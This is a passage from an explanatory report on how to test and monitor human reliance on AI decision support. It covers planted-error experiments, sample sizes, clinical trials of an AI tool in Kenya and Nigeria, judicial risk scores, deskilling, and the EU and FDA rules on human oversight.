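A good model may make too few mistakes for testers to see how people handle them, so testers use seeded errors, which are wrong recommendations inserted on purpose. The best seeded errors are mistakes the model really made in the silent trial. Invented errors can be too easy to spot, like an extreme dose, or too artificial, like a false sentence that doesn't fit the rest of the answer.

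Some of the planted errors should be warnings that the AI fails to give. *MDEF-AI* (Karraz and Shahin, 2026) proposes a framework for evaluating medical decision support that follows the AI's influence from its design, through the clinician's response, to the patient's safety. The framework also covers surrounding conditions, such as workload, and how experience with the system changes later behaviour. It uses the term "AI Omission Trust" for treating the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is safe. A radiologist might look less carefully at a scan because the software found nothing, and the hospital would then record the missed tumour as the radiologist's mistake alone.

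Karraz and Shahin have not tested their conceptual framework, and its central idea is less new than they suggest. They treat automation bias as a response to advice that is present, but the aviation researchers had included omission errors in it decades earlier. Karraz and Shahin also argue that making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice can't help when there is no alert, but it could if the radiologist recorded a reading of every scan before learning whether the software had flagged it. They are right, though, that a test with only false alarms would miss people who have stopped looking for themselves.

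Planted errors also change how people behave. Wolfe and colleagues' luggage experiment showed that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. If one recommendation in five is wrong during the test but only one in 20 is wrong at work, analysts will probably be more alert in the test. They may also lose confidence in the AI and reject more of its good advice. Testers can estimate how much the error rate affects behavior by giving some participants far fewer errors than others. Otherwise, they should assume that analysts would catch a smaller share of errors at work than in the test.

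The length of the test may have the opposite effect. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, a study from LMU Munich and the research institute fortiss, Zhang, Tong and colleagues had 47 people read 50 short biographies and choose each person's occupation from five options. A model's prediction appeared above each biography, and exactly one prediction in every block of five was wrong. Among people who did all 50 in one session, over-reliance rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block, or 13 points between the first block and the last. People also spent less and less time on each biography.

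The researchers suspected that long, tiring sessions might be causing the over-reliance that such studies report. They had some participants do ten sessions of five biographies, at least an hour apart, but this made no clear difference. That doesn't rule out tiredness or boredom, because these participants complained about the number of sessions. People may also come to trust an AI as they use it, which would happen at work too.

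The bank's test should therefore last about as long as a normal stretch of work. An analyst who handles 120 payments a day does far more than fifty cases, though fifty in a row may be unrealistic for a doctor with six patients. Testers should spread the planted errors over the whole session in random order, so they can compare early errors with late ones.

### How many people does the test need?

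Suppose analysts accept 40% of wrong recommendations, and the bank hopes that a confidence display will reduce this to 25%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size if it is real (80% power), and only a 5% chance of finding a difference if the display does nothing. Call the two rates p₁ and p₂. The number of wrong-advice decisions needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

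n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.0225 ≈ 149

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The formula assumes that the decisions are independent, which would be true if 149 people each made one. If the same person makes several, they tell the bank less, because a trusting analyst will tend to accept all of them. With m wrong recommendations per person and a correlation of ρ between one person's decisions, the number of decisions has to increase by a factor of

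1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If each person sees six wrong recommendations and the correlation between the same person's decisions is 0.2, the factor is 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2. Each group then needs 298 decisions, which requires 50 people.

| Wrong recommendations per person | Factor | Decisions per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 149 | 149 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 179 | 90 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 298 | 50 |
| 12 | 3.2 | 477 | 40 |

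Doubling the errors each analyst saw from six to 12 would reduce each group by only ten people. The bank would still need about 30 people however many errors it showed them, because it is trying to learn about analysts in general, not a few in detail.

If the AI is normally wrong 5% of the time, each person would have to review 120 payments to encounter six errors, which takes four hours at two minutes a payment. If the testers make one recommendation in five wrong, each person needs to review only 30 payments, which takes an hour.

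The bank also has to check that the display doesn't make analysts reject correct recommendations. Each group would make 1,200 decisions about correct recommendations, 24 per person. With the same correlation, these provide only as much information as about 214 independent decisions. That is enough to detect a rise in the rejection rate from 10% to 20%, but not from 10% to 15%, which would take about 680 independent decisions per group.

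A rise from 10% to 15% in the share of right recommendations that analysts reject could still matter a lot. In 1,000 ordinary payments, 50 recommendations are wrong and 950 are right. With the display, analysts would accept 7.5 fewer wrong recommendations and reject 47.5 more right ones. The test would probably detect the first effect and miss the second. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the costs the bank wrote down at the start. If missing that rise would be expensive, the bank needs to test more people rather than give each person more payments.

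### What 15 users can show

Medical device tests are often much smaller. The FDA recommends at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, so a device for both nurses and patients should be tested with at least 30. The guidance cites a study by Faulkner, who had 60 people use a piece of software and then drew repeated samples from the group. Samples of five found an average of 86% of the known problems, but the worst sample found only 55%. Samples of 15 found 97% on average and 90% at worst.

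These figures concern interface faults, such as a confusing menu, that many users will run into. They don't measure how often users make a particular mistake. If all 15 people catch a planted error, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 18%, at 95% confidence. If the rate is p, the chance that all 15 succeed is (1 − p)¹⁵, which falls to 5% when p is about 18%. Showing at the same confidence that the rate is below 5% would take 59 people with no failures.

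The FDA calls validation testing primarily qualitative and says its purpose is to find and fix the causes of mistakes, not to count how often they happen. The consultancy Research Collective lists three changes in a recent revision of the guidance, none of them to the advice on sample size. A company can reasonably use 15 people to find out whether anyone confuses "release" with "hold", but it shouldn't cite that test as proof that analysts will catch the AI's errors.

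### Passing, failing and testing again

The bank should choose its outcomes and pass marks before the test. If it tests ten unrelated outcomes at the 5% significance level and the AI affects none of them, the chance that at least one will look like a real effect is about 40%. People who have spent months working on the tool will be tempted to build their report around that result.

The main pass mark could be that analysts with the AI lose less money per 1,000 payments than analysts without it. Because wrong advice is more common in the test than in real work, the testers have to calculate losses separately for right and wrong advice, then weight them by how common each is in real work. The bank could also limit a particular danger, for example by requiring that analysts accept no more than 25% of wrong recommendations to release a payment. It should decide in advance whether the observed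 rate or the whole confidence interval has to meet that limit. With 298 decisions from 50 people, the true rate could easily be 32% when the observed rate is 25%.

The FDA advises device makers to time a task in the final test only if they have already identified speed as critical. A bank should name time as an outcome from the start, because an AI that doubles the time per payment may not be worth having even if it prevents some fraud.

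Interviews after the test help explain the mistakes. An analyst who accepted a wrong recommendation may not have noticed the problem, or may have noticed it and assumed that the AI knew better. A clearer display might help in the first case, and clearer authority to overrule the AI in the second. Interviewers should ask what happened before they reveal which errors were planted, or people may claim to have had doubts all along. They do have to reveal the errors eventually, and Festor and colleagues told the doctors in their study afterwards that the recommendations were artificial, so that the experience would not affect how the doctors regarded real systems.

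Interviewing people who made no mistakes is also worthwhile. In a hypothetical example from the FDA, three users begin flushing a drug line while it is still attached to the patient. They say the options on the screen confused them, and two users who did it correctly say the same. The maker changes the screen and repeats the test. The FDA doesn't accept more training or better instructions as a remedy unless new test results show that they work.

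Researchers who go on to try a medical system in a small number of real cases can use DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline that Vasey and colleagues published in 2022. It lists what to report, including the users, their training, how often the users agreed with the AI and what errors occurred. It doesn't set a pass mark, so a study can follow it fully and still show that a tool is unsafe.

Software changes often, and after each change the company has to decide whether to test again. The FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026) sorts changes into three categories by how much evidence the company should submit. At a public briefing in July 2026, officials gave the example of software that detects lesions in the gut. If the company improves the detection algorithm without changing the interface, it only has to submit a short statement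 and summary. A company that replaces the plain screen for programming an implanted drug pump with a colour touchscreen should submit a new validation test.

This makes sense for mistakes caused by a confusing screen, but less sense for over-reliance, which can change even when the screen stays the same. If the new algorithm misses fewer lesions, doctors may search less carefully for the ones it still misses. The categories cover only what a company submits, and the FDA still expects companies to decide for themselves when to test. A company that changes its model should at least repeat the planted-error part of the test, using mistakes the new model makes.

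### Planting errors in live work

In a simulation, a planted error can't hurt a patient. Festor and colleagues also had ethical approval and the doctors' written consent. Planting wrong advice about a real patient would endanger someone who hadn't agreed to it, and hiding a correct warning to see whether the doctor notices the problem would be just as bad. A second person could intercept the mistake, but might miss it too.

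A fictitious case is much safer than false advice about a real one. Airports already use fictitious cases in threat image projection software, which adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags and tells the screener afterwards that the weapon wasn't real. The bank could put invented payments in the queue, as long as its systems couldn't send any money. A hospital would have to be more careful, because an invented patient might lead someone to order a drug or call a colleague away from a real patient.

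Live planting can also avoid much of the distortion caused by a high error rate. If one payment in 100 is invented and comes with wrong advice, an analyst who handles 120 payments a day will see about six of these in a week, as many as in the hour-long test. The overall error rate rises only from 5% to about 6%, and the extra work takes each analyst about 12 minutes.

The bank should tell analysts that some payments are invented, without saying which. This will probably make them more careful. In a one-week test that would exaggerate how well they normally perform, but if the bank plants invented payments permanently, the extra care is a benefit. Analysts are unlikely to accept the arrangement if they expect to be punished for their results, and the results are too imprecise to justify punishment anyway. Someone who misses three of six planted errors could have a true miss rate anywhere from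 12% to 88%.

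## Do the results hold in real workplaces and after long use?

A workflow test lasts hours or days, but staff may use the AI for years. Trials in working clinics and courts can show whether better decisions benefit the people they affect, and whether the improvement lasts.

### One tool in two studies

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a supervised internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o whenever the officer finishes a key part of the record, such as the diagnosis. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell offers advice that the officer can leave unread. A red alert interrupts until the officer acknowledges it, but the officer still makes every decision. An earlier version ran only when staff clicked a button, which they did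 in about 60% of visits.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study by Penda and OpenAI. From late January to mid-April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers at 15 clinics. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits, and doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 without knowing which officers had the tool. From March onwards, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The published figures imply that about 29% of visits with the tool had a diagnostic error, compared with 35% without it, and about 49% had a treatment error, compared with 57%.

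These ratings have weaknesses. When two doctors rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly more often than chance on whether it contained an error. The doctors saw only the written record, so an officer who wrote fuller notes because of an alert could score better for the same care. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. In follow-up calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered.

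A second study, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues' *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), mainly measured patient outcomes. Between April and July 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

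Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group, but after adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77). The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

In the trial, experts also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits and were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had AI Consult. In both studies, the tool improved the notes without a clear effect on patients.

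Part of the explanation is that most of these patients recover anyway. The doctors in the first study found an error in about half of all treatment plans, yet treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the trial. Many of the errors must have been too minor to matter within two weeks, or the illness cleared up regardless. Other errors, such as missing high blood pressure, may cause harm years later. But the trial found no clear difference in how often officers diagnosed high blood pressure or correctly used antibiotics for patients with a fever.

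The trial could also have missed a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. Their central estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer to one more. At about four cents per patient, model fees would come to $8 for each failure prevented if the central estimate were right, which would be excellent value.

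Some officers in the control group may have already used AI Consult. The trial began four days after the rollout study ended, in nearly the same clinics. If the researchers made new group assignments for the trial, some officers in the control group had just spent weeks using the tool, and anything they had learned from it would make the two groups more alike.

### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

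The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult, but the adjusted odds were lower, probably because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, the AI group saw 329 of the patients in the analysis and the control group saw 24. At the Pipeline clinic, the AI group saw 90 and the control group saw 585. If the AI group worked more often at clinics where treatment fails more often, its overall failure rate would look worse even if the tool helped.

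This invented example has two clinics, and the AI lowers the failure rate by a fifth at both:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Failures at clinic A | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 16 of 2,000 (0.8%) |
| Failures at clinic B | 80 of 2,000 (4.0%) | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) |
| Failures at both | 110 of 5,000 (2.20%) | 112 of 5,000 (2.24%) |

The AI group has more failures in total because it saw more patients at clinic B. Comparing officers within each clinic removes this distortion, so the adjusted result deserves more weight than the raw one, though it is still uncertain. The estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the overall average.

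### What staff did with the alerts

In the first weeks of the 2025 rollout, showing officers the alerts hardly changed what they did. AI Consult also ran silently for the officers without access, so Penda knew which alerts they would have seen. In both groups, 35–40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, which Penda called "left in red".

Penda then began coaching. Respected colleagues at each clinic showed others how they used the tool, and managers told officers their own left-in-red rate and how it compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among officers with AI Consult and stayed at 40% among those without it. The reduction in treatment errors also grew, from 4.3% in the first month to 12.7% afterwards, although the confidence intervals overlap.

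Coaching may not explain all of the improvement. During the first month, Penda also cut the tool's average response time to under three seconds and adjusted the alerts to reduce alert fatigue, and officers gained practice throughout. The officers who left the most alerts unresolved got worse again toward the end, so coaching didn't work for everyone.

The researchers in the later trial added no incentives to use the tool. Their experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. They also judged whether the officer's response was justified:

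| Officer's response to the advice | Alerts | Response justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 (8%) |

Under-reliance was a bigger problem than over-reliance with these alerts. The experts disapproved of 214 cases in which an officer rejected the advice, but only 15 in which an officer followed it fully. Patients may have done no better partly because officers rejected good advice.

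Reviewing only the red alerts can't reveal over-reliance on green ticks. In the 2025 study, doctors found a treatment error in 34% of the visits where AI Consult's final verdict on the treatment was green, compared with 68% where it was red. An officer who took green as approval would therefore miss many errors. The red alerts were often wrong too, as the doctors found no treatment error in about a third of the plans left in red.

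### When a doctor examines the same patient

A reviewer who reads only the notes can't tell whether the clinician missed a symptom or failed to write it down. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by having a doctor examine every patient too. Their working paper, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, has not yet been peer reviewed.

The study took place at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers with a three-year diploma saw 660 patients. For each patient, they wrote a care plan, read a language model's comments and wrote a revised plan. A doctor at the clinic then examined the patients independently and treated them, so neither of the health worker's plans could harm anyone. Afterwards, the doctor rated both plans without being told which came first. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection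 and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms.

Health workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients and the diagnoses for 41% in response to the model's comments, and said the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of cases. But the doctors found something wrong with 64% of the original plans, and the revised plans were not measurably better. The share of plans that left out a needed drug fell by 2.5 percentage points, from 38%, but health workers also ordered more tests that the doctors considered useless.

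The laboratory test results were no better. After reading the comments, health workers ordered 27 more anaemia tests and 15 more tests for urinary infections, and one of each was positive. They dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, which saved money, and one that would have been positive. For that last patient, the model had advised confirming a positive malaria test before treatment, but the health worker removed the test from the plan and kept the drug.

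Three academic doctors reviewed the notes for 59 of the patients and found that the share of plans with errors was about 16 percentage points lower for the revised plans than for the originals. The doctors who had examined these patients found a drop of only about four points, which could have been due to chance. The academics may have been better at recognising long-term risks, especially from high blood pressure. But the clinic doctors had met the patients and may have had good reason to doubt that more treatment would help. The 59 cases were also unusual, because the researchers picked patients whose original plans had serious problems or whose plans had changed greatly in quality.

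This disagreement is a reason for caution about the better notes in Kenya, but it doesn't prove that only the notes improved there, because the tools worked differently. AI Consult interrupted only for serious concerns, while the model in Nigeria suggested almost four changes per patient.

Another language model, GPT-5, classified each of those suggestions by whether it would bring the plan closer to the doctor's. Health workers followed about 37% of the suggestions that would have done so and 34% of those that would have moved the plan further away. These rates are similar, so the health workers were hardly filtering the advice. This is a rough check, and the doctors' plans are an imperfect standard, but a health worker who could reliably spot bad suggestions should have produced a wider gap.

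### Risk scores in a courtroom

Evidence from real workplaces outside medicine is scarcer. One of the best examples is a field experiment on an American judge's decisions about people awaiting trial. It tested the Public Safety Assessment, an algorithm that rates the risk that someone will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. The researchers randomly chose which cases came with the assessment, and the judge made every decision.

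*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) found in preliminary data that the risk assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. However, it may have made the judge more lenient toward women and stricter toward men it rated as risky. If so, the small average effect could hide changes that matter a great deal to the people involved.

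It's difficult to measure whether such decisions are right, because if a judge keeps someone in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have come to court. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024) found a way to use the random assignment to compare the accuracy of the judge alone, the judge with the algorithm and the algorithm alone. The algorithm's recommendations did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate.

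A judge may have had good reason to depart from the recommendations. Imai and colleagues found that the recommendations might be unnecessarily harsh unless a community puts great weight on preventing missed court dates and new crimes. A judge who followed them more closely could therefore have jailed more people for little benefit.

This result comes from a single judge, who can't represent the whole profession, but it fits the wider evidence. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, concludes that these tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. It also finds large gaps in what researchers know about how judges' responses differ.

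The judge saw the assessment in some cases but not in others, so what the judge learned from the cases with it may have affected decisions in the cases without it. Imai and colleagues tested for this and found no evidence of it, though they acknowledge that their test may have been too weak to detect it.

### Four effects of using an AI for months

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, offer a way to describe how an AI's effect changes as people get used to it. Suppose a bank starts giving an AI to some of its fraud analysts in January. In June, it compares analysts with different histories on similar payments. These figures are invented:

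| Analysts in June | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Have never had the AI | 80% |
| Are using it for the first time | 86% |
| Have used it since January | 78% |
| Used it since January and have just lost it | 75% |

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects, each of which is a difference between two of these rows:

- global effect = continuous use − never used = 78 − 80 = −2 points
- immediate effect = first use − never used = 86 − 80 = +6 points
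- habituation effect = continuous use − first use = 78 − 86 = −8 points
- skilling effect = just lost it − never used = 75 − 80 = −5 points

The global effect is always the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, because the result for first use cancels out:

(first use − never used) + (continuous use − first use) = continuous use − never used

In the example, +6 and −8 add up to −2. A one-day test would find that the AI improves decisions by six points, so the bank would buy a system that makes its analysts' decisions slightly worse by June.

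An AI might also confuse people at first and help them once they learn how it tends to behave. A short test would then lead the bank to reject a useful system. For such a tool, Wang and Baiocchi suggest a simpler display, or realistic practice before people use it on real cases. If the benefit fades instead, they suggest regular refresher training, or showing advice only on the cases where it's most likely to help.

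A habituation effect of −8 could mean that analysts have stopped checking the AI's advice, or that false alarms have annoyed them so much that they ignore it. To tell these apart, the bank would need to know how often analysts accept right and wrong advice. Interviews would help explain their behavior.

Performance can also change for reasons unrelated to habituation, such as a new kind of fraud. Suppose the immediate effect falls from +9 points in January to +6 in June, while the global effect falls from +9 to −2. Of the 11-point fall in the global effect, three points come from changes that would have affected first-time users too, and habituation accounts for the other eight.

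### Why randomising case by case can mislead

Many researchers give each person the AI on a random selection of cases. Of the 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, 52 randomised individual decisions. The method is efficient because it compares each person's decisions with the AI to their own decisions without it, but it assumes that using the AI on one case doesn't affect how the person handles the next.

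Suppose the bank gives every analyst the AI on a random half of payments from January to June. Suppose also that habituation and loss of skill both grow in proportion to how often analysts use it. By June, they have half of each effect:

- with the AI: 86 − 4 = 82% correct
- without the AI: 80 − 2.5 = 77.5% correct

The trial reports a gain of 4.5 points, although giving analysts the AI on every payment would leave the bank two points worse off. The comparison is misleading because the analysts have only half got used to the AI when they work with it, and their own skill has already declined when they work without it. This decline makes the AI look better, but the trial would have reported a gain of two points even if their skill had held steady.

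In one of Wang and Baiocchi's mathematical examples, people agree with the algorithm more often as they use it. If the algorithm is usually right, this growing automation bias raises their average accuracy, even though they also accept more of its mistakes. A trial that randomises case by case then understates the algorithm's benefit, because people use it less than they would in normal practice. If people develop alert fatigue instead, the trial overstates the benefit.

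Assigning each person to have the AI always or never gives an unbiased estimate of the global effect, and Penda used this kind of design. But it can't separate the immediate effect from habituation, or show what happens when people lose the AI. Wang and Baiocchi therefore propose a "stepped double wedge", which staggers when people start and stop using the AI. At the bank, some analysts would have the AI throughout and some would never have it. Others would start in February, March or a later month, and the rest would begin with the AI and lose it on similarly staggered dates.

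In June, the bank can measure the effect of first use in analysts who are just starting with the AI, and the effect of withdrawal in those who have just stopped. Analysts due to start in July still count as never having used it, and those due to stop in July still count as continuous users. The bank can repeat these comparisons monthly to see how quickly each effect develops.

But the design needs many people. In simulations of growing automation bias, it needed at least 175 people to estimate the global effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation when past use had a strong influence, and nearly 3,700 when the influence was weak. The median trial in the review had 89. A small company might get a better estimate of the global effect by assigning people to always or never have the AI, though it wouldn't learn about habituation.

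The design also assumes that colleagues don't influence each other, which is unlikely in an open-plan office. A company could deal with this by assigning whole offices instead of individuals, but it would need a lot of offices. The design further assumes that the algorithm stays the same, and Wang and Baiocchi note that language models break this assumption when they adapt to their users.

Only 51 of the 274 trials (19%) examined how the effect changed with repeated use or whether it lasted after people lost the AI. The exact count is uncertain because an AI tool found and screened the papers and a single researcher checked the details. The typical trial was too short to provide much evidence about long use, since the median number of decisions per person was 28. Three-quarters of the trials took place in a laboratory or used invented cases.

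### Do people lose skill?

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied procedures done without AI at four centres in Poland, before and after the centres introduced AI to point out possible growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after.

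A fall of six points is large enough to worry about, since a missed adenoma can turn into cancer. But the study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall, such as different patients or busier doctors. Measuring AI's effect on skill requires a comparison group of doctors who went without AI over the same period, and the study didn't have one.

The doctors were also still using the AI on other patients. They may still have been able to recognise an adenoma but searched less carefully without prompts on the screen. If so, their performance might recover soon after the AI was removed, whereas lost knowledge would take longer to rebuild. Patients are worse off either way, but a hospital would need to know whether its doctors had lost knowledge or were searching less carefully before choosing a remedy.

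Some evidence from Kenya points in the other direction. Among officers with AI Consult, the share of visits in which the tool's first response to any part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35% during the 2025 study. For officers without access, it stayed between 45% and 50%. Those with the tool seem to have learned to avoid some mistakes before it flagged them. They may also have learned to write notes that GPT-4o is less likely to mark red, which is a less valuable skill. To find out, Penda would have had to take the tool away from some of these officers and assess the care they then gave.

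AI Consult comments on what an officer has already written, while the colonoscopy software points out growths as the doctor searches. People may learn more from being corrected than from having part of the work done for them, but two studies of such different jobs can't establish this.

### Monitoring after release

Most organisations will never run a staggered trial, and even a good trial covers only a limited period. Agweyu and colleagues warn that their results apply to one version of the model. Employers therefore have to keep checking how staff use the AI after its release.

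Workplace evaluations usually start with an override log, which records each recommendation, what the person decided and preferably why. Penda's records covered more than 8,000 AI responses a day. Managers used the left-in-red rate to find officers who hadn't seen the alerts, hadn't read them or had chosen to ignore them.

A rate like this can be harmful as a target, because an officer can clear a red alert by fixing a real problem, by following bad advice or by rewording the notes. Override rates are just as ambiguous. If the bank's analysts override 8% of recommendations in January and 3% in June, the AI may have improved or the analysts may have stopped checking.

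The bank therefore also has to audit the advice that people accept, because reviewing only the overrides would miss the errors nobody caught. Suppose its analysts accept 9,200 of 10,000 recommendations in a month and override the other 800. An auditor picks 300 of the accepted ones at random and finds that six were wrong. That 2% error rate suggests about 184 accepted errors in the month, though the true number could be from about 70 to 400.

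Auditors should judge each case before they see the AI's recommendation, which may mislead them as it did the analysts. They should also include cases where the AI raised no concern. The Nigerian study suggests checking cases against something other than the written record where possible, such as a laboratory result or a customer's later complaint. Complaints and incident reports are not enough by themselves, because people report only the harm they notice and connect to the decision.

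Random audits are slow to find serious errors if the AI rarely makes them. Hunter and colleagues propose a more direct check in *Monitoring Human Dependence on AI Systems with Reliance Drills* (2024). In a reliance drill, an organisation deliberately gives staff flawed AI advice to see whether they notice. The invented payments in the bank's queue would be one example. Hunter and colleagues also discuss how a hospital might run one with its doctors.

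Drills are especially useful for spotting habituation, because the organisation can repeat them with errors of similar difficulty. Suppose the bank's analysts accept 30% of planted errors in January and 55% in June. The bank should also check how often they accept correct advice. If they now accept 98% of it, up from 90%, they are probably approving nearly everything, and the bank might give them fewer payments to review or make the evidence easier to open. If they still accept 90%, they may be checking as often as before but missing a particular kind of error, and training on that error would help more.

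Hunter and colleagues argue for drills but have not run a trial showing that drills reduce over-reliance. Staff may also learn to spot the kinds of error that managers think to plant but still miss the ones the AI makes. The bank can reduce this risk by using errors from its latest audit in its next drill.

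## What do regulators require, and what do AI developers test?

So far, the bank has run its tests and drills voluntarily. The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" uses of AI, such as ranking job applicants or assessing whether someone can repay a loan, but it exempts financial fraud detection. If the same bank used AI to advise its loan officers, the Act would require human oversight, though it is less clear that anyone would have to test whether the oversight worked.

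### What the AI Act asks of overseers

The Act divides duties between providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, which use it in their work. Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

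Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, and planted errors still misled the AI-trained doctors in Qazi and colleagues' first trial. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce and that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider may explain automation bias well in its manual, but it can't stop an employer from giving each loan officer only four minutes per case.

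Article 14 adds a second check for software that identifies people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of them would accept 40% of false matches and their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept only 16%. But a lookalike who fools one reviewer will often fool the other, so the protection is weaker than that. EU or national lawmakers can also waive the check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do great harm.

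Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and keep its logs for at least six months. "Support" could include enough time to check the advice, but the article doesn't mention time or caseloads. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies often point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. A chart can list the people who are supposed to review the loans without showing how much wrong advice they accept.

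Neither Article 9 nor Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions a test with users. A regulator could still ask for one, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective and Article 9 requires providers to test that high-risk systems comply with the part of the Act that includes Article 14. A provider could reply that clear instructions, a list of known weaknesses and a stop button are enough.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Delays to the technical standards were one reason for the postponement. A provider that follows the official standards can presume it complies with the requirements they cover. If the standard for human oversight included tests with planted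 errors and measured acceptance rates, such tests could become routine without any change to the law.

### When American doctors have time to check

In the United States, the FDA makes the user's ability to check advice a condition for leaving medical software unregulated. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision support from the definition of a medical device. The agency explains how it reads that exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which replaced a 2022 version, as the law firm Cooley notes in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The guidance isn't binding, but it tells companies which products the agency expects to oversee. Software falls outside the device rules only if it meets four criteria:

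1. It doesn't process medical images or signals, such as a continuous heart trace.
2. It works with medical information such as symptoms, test results and treatment guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to health professionals without replacing or directing their judgment.
4. It lets them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

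Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth criterion, because the FDA considers it unlikely that a professional would have time for the review. In one FDA example, a program predicts a patient's risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. It technically fails the third criterion because it gives a single answer instead of several options. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for such software if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. But if the same program predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours, it remains a regulated device.

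The 2022 guidance considered time pressure under the third criterion. At a briefing in March, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA officials explained that time pressure now counts only under the fourth. This keeps urgent software within the device rules, because the new leniency applies only to failure to meet the third criterion. The officials added that not every 24-hour prediction would fail, and that software for intensive care isn't a device just because its patients are very ill.

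The guidance says that automation bias increases in urgent situations, citing a 2004 paper by Cummings. Experiments on time pressure have had more mixed results, but the rule doesn't depend on urgency making people more trusting, because a doctor who has no time to read the reasons can't check them.

It's less certain that doctors who do have time will use it. The FDA recommends that software describe in plain language how its developers built and validated it, and that it point out missing or unexpected patient data. This makes a review possible, but explanations can also make wrong advice more convincing, and Warren and colleagues found that they can discourage people from opening the evidence. A company could therefore increase over-reliance by adding explanations to keep its product outside the device rules.

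Only a test with doctors would show this. The guidance says that developers may need usability testing "in some cases". When asked at the briefing what evidence would be suitable, an official said the FDA had no specific recommendations but might request usability testing information if it doubted that a product met the fourth criterion. The agency's demands for human factors testing of devices don't apply to a product that falls outside the definition of a device, so its exemption may rest on an untested assumption about doctors. Products built on language models can also qualify for the exemption if they sufficiently enable independent review.

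The FDA issued the revision without seeking public comment. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) call this unusual for changes of this size. They report that the agency's commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

### Can a human reviewer make a bad system acceptable?

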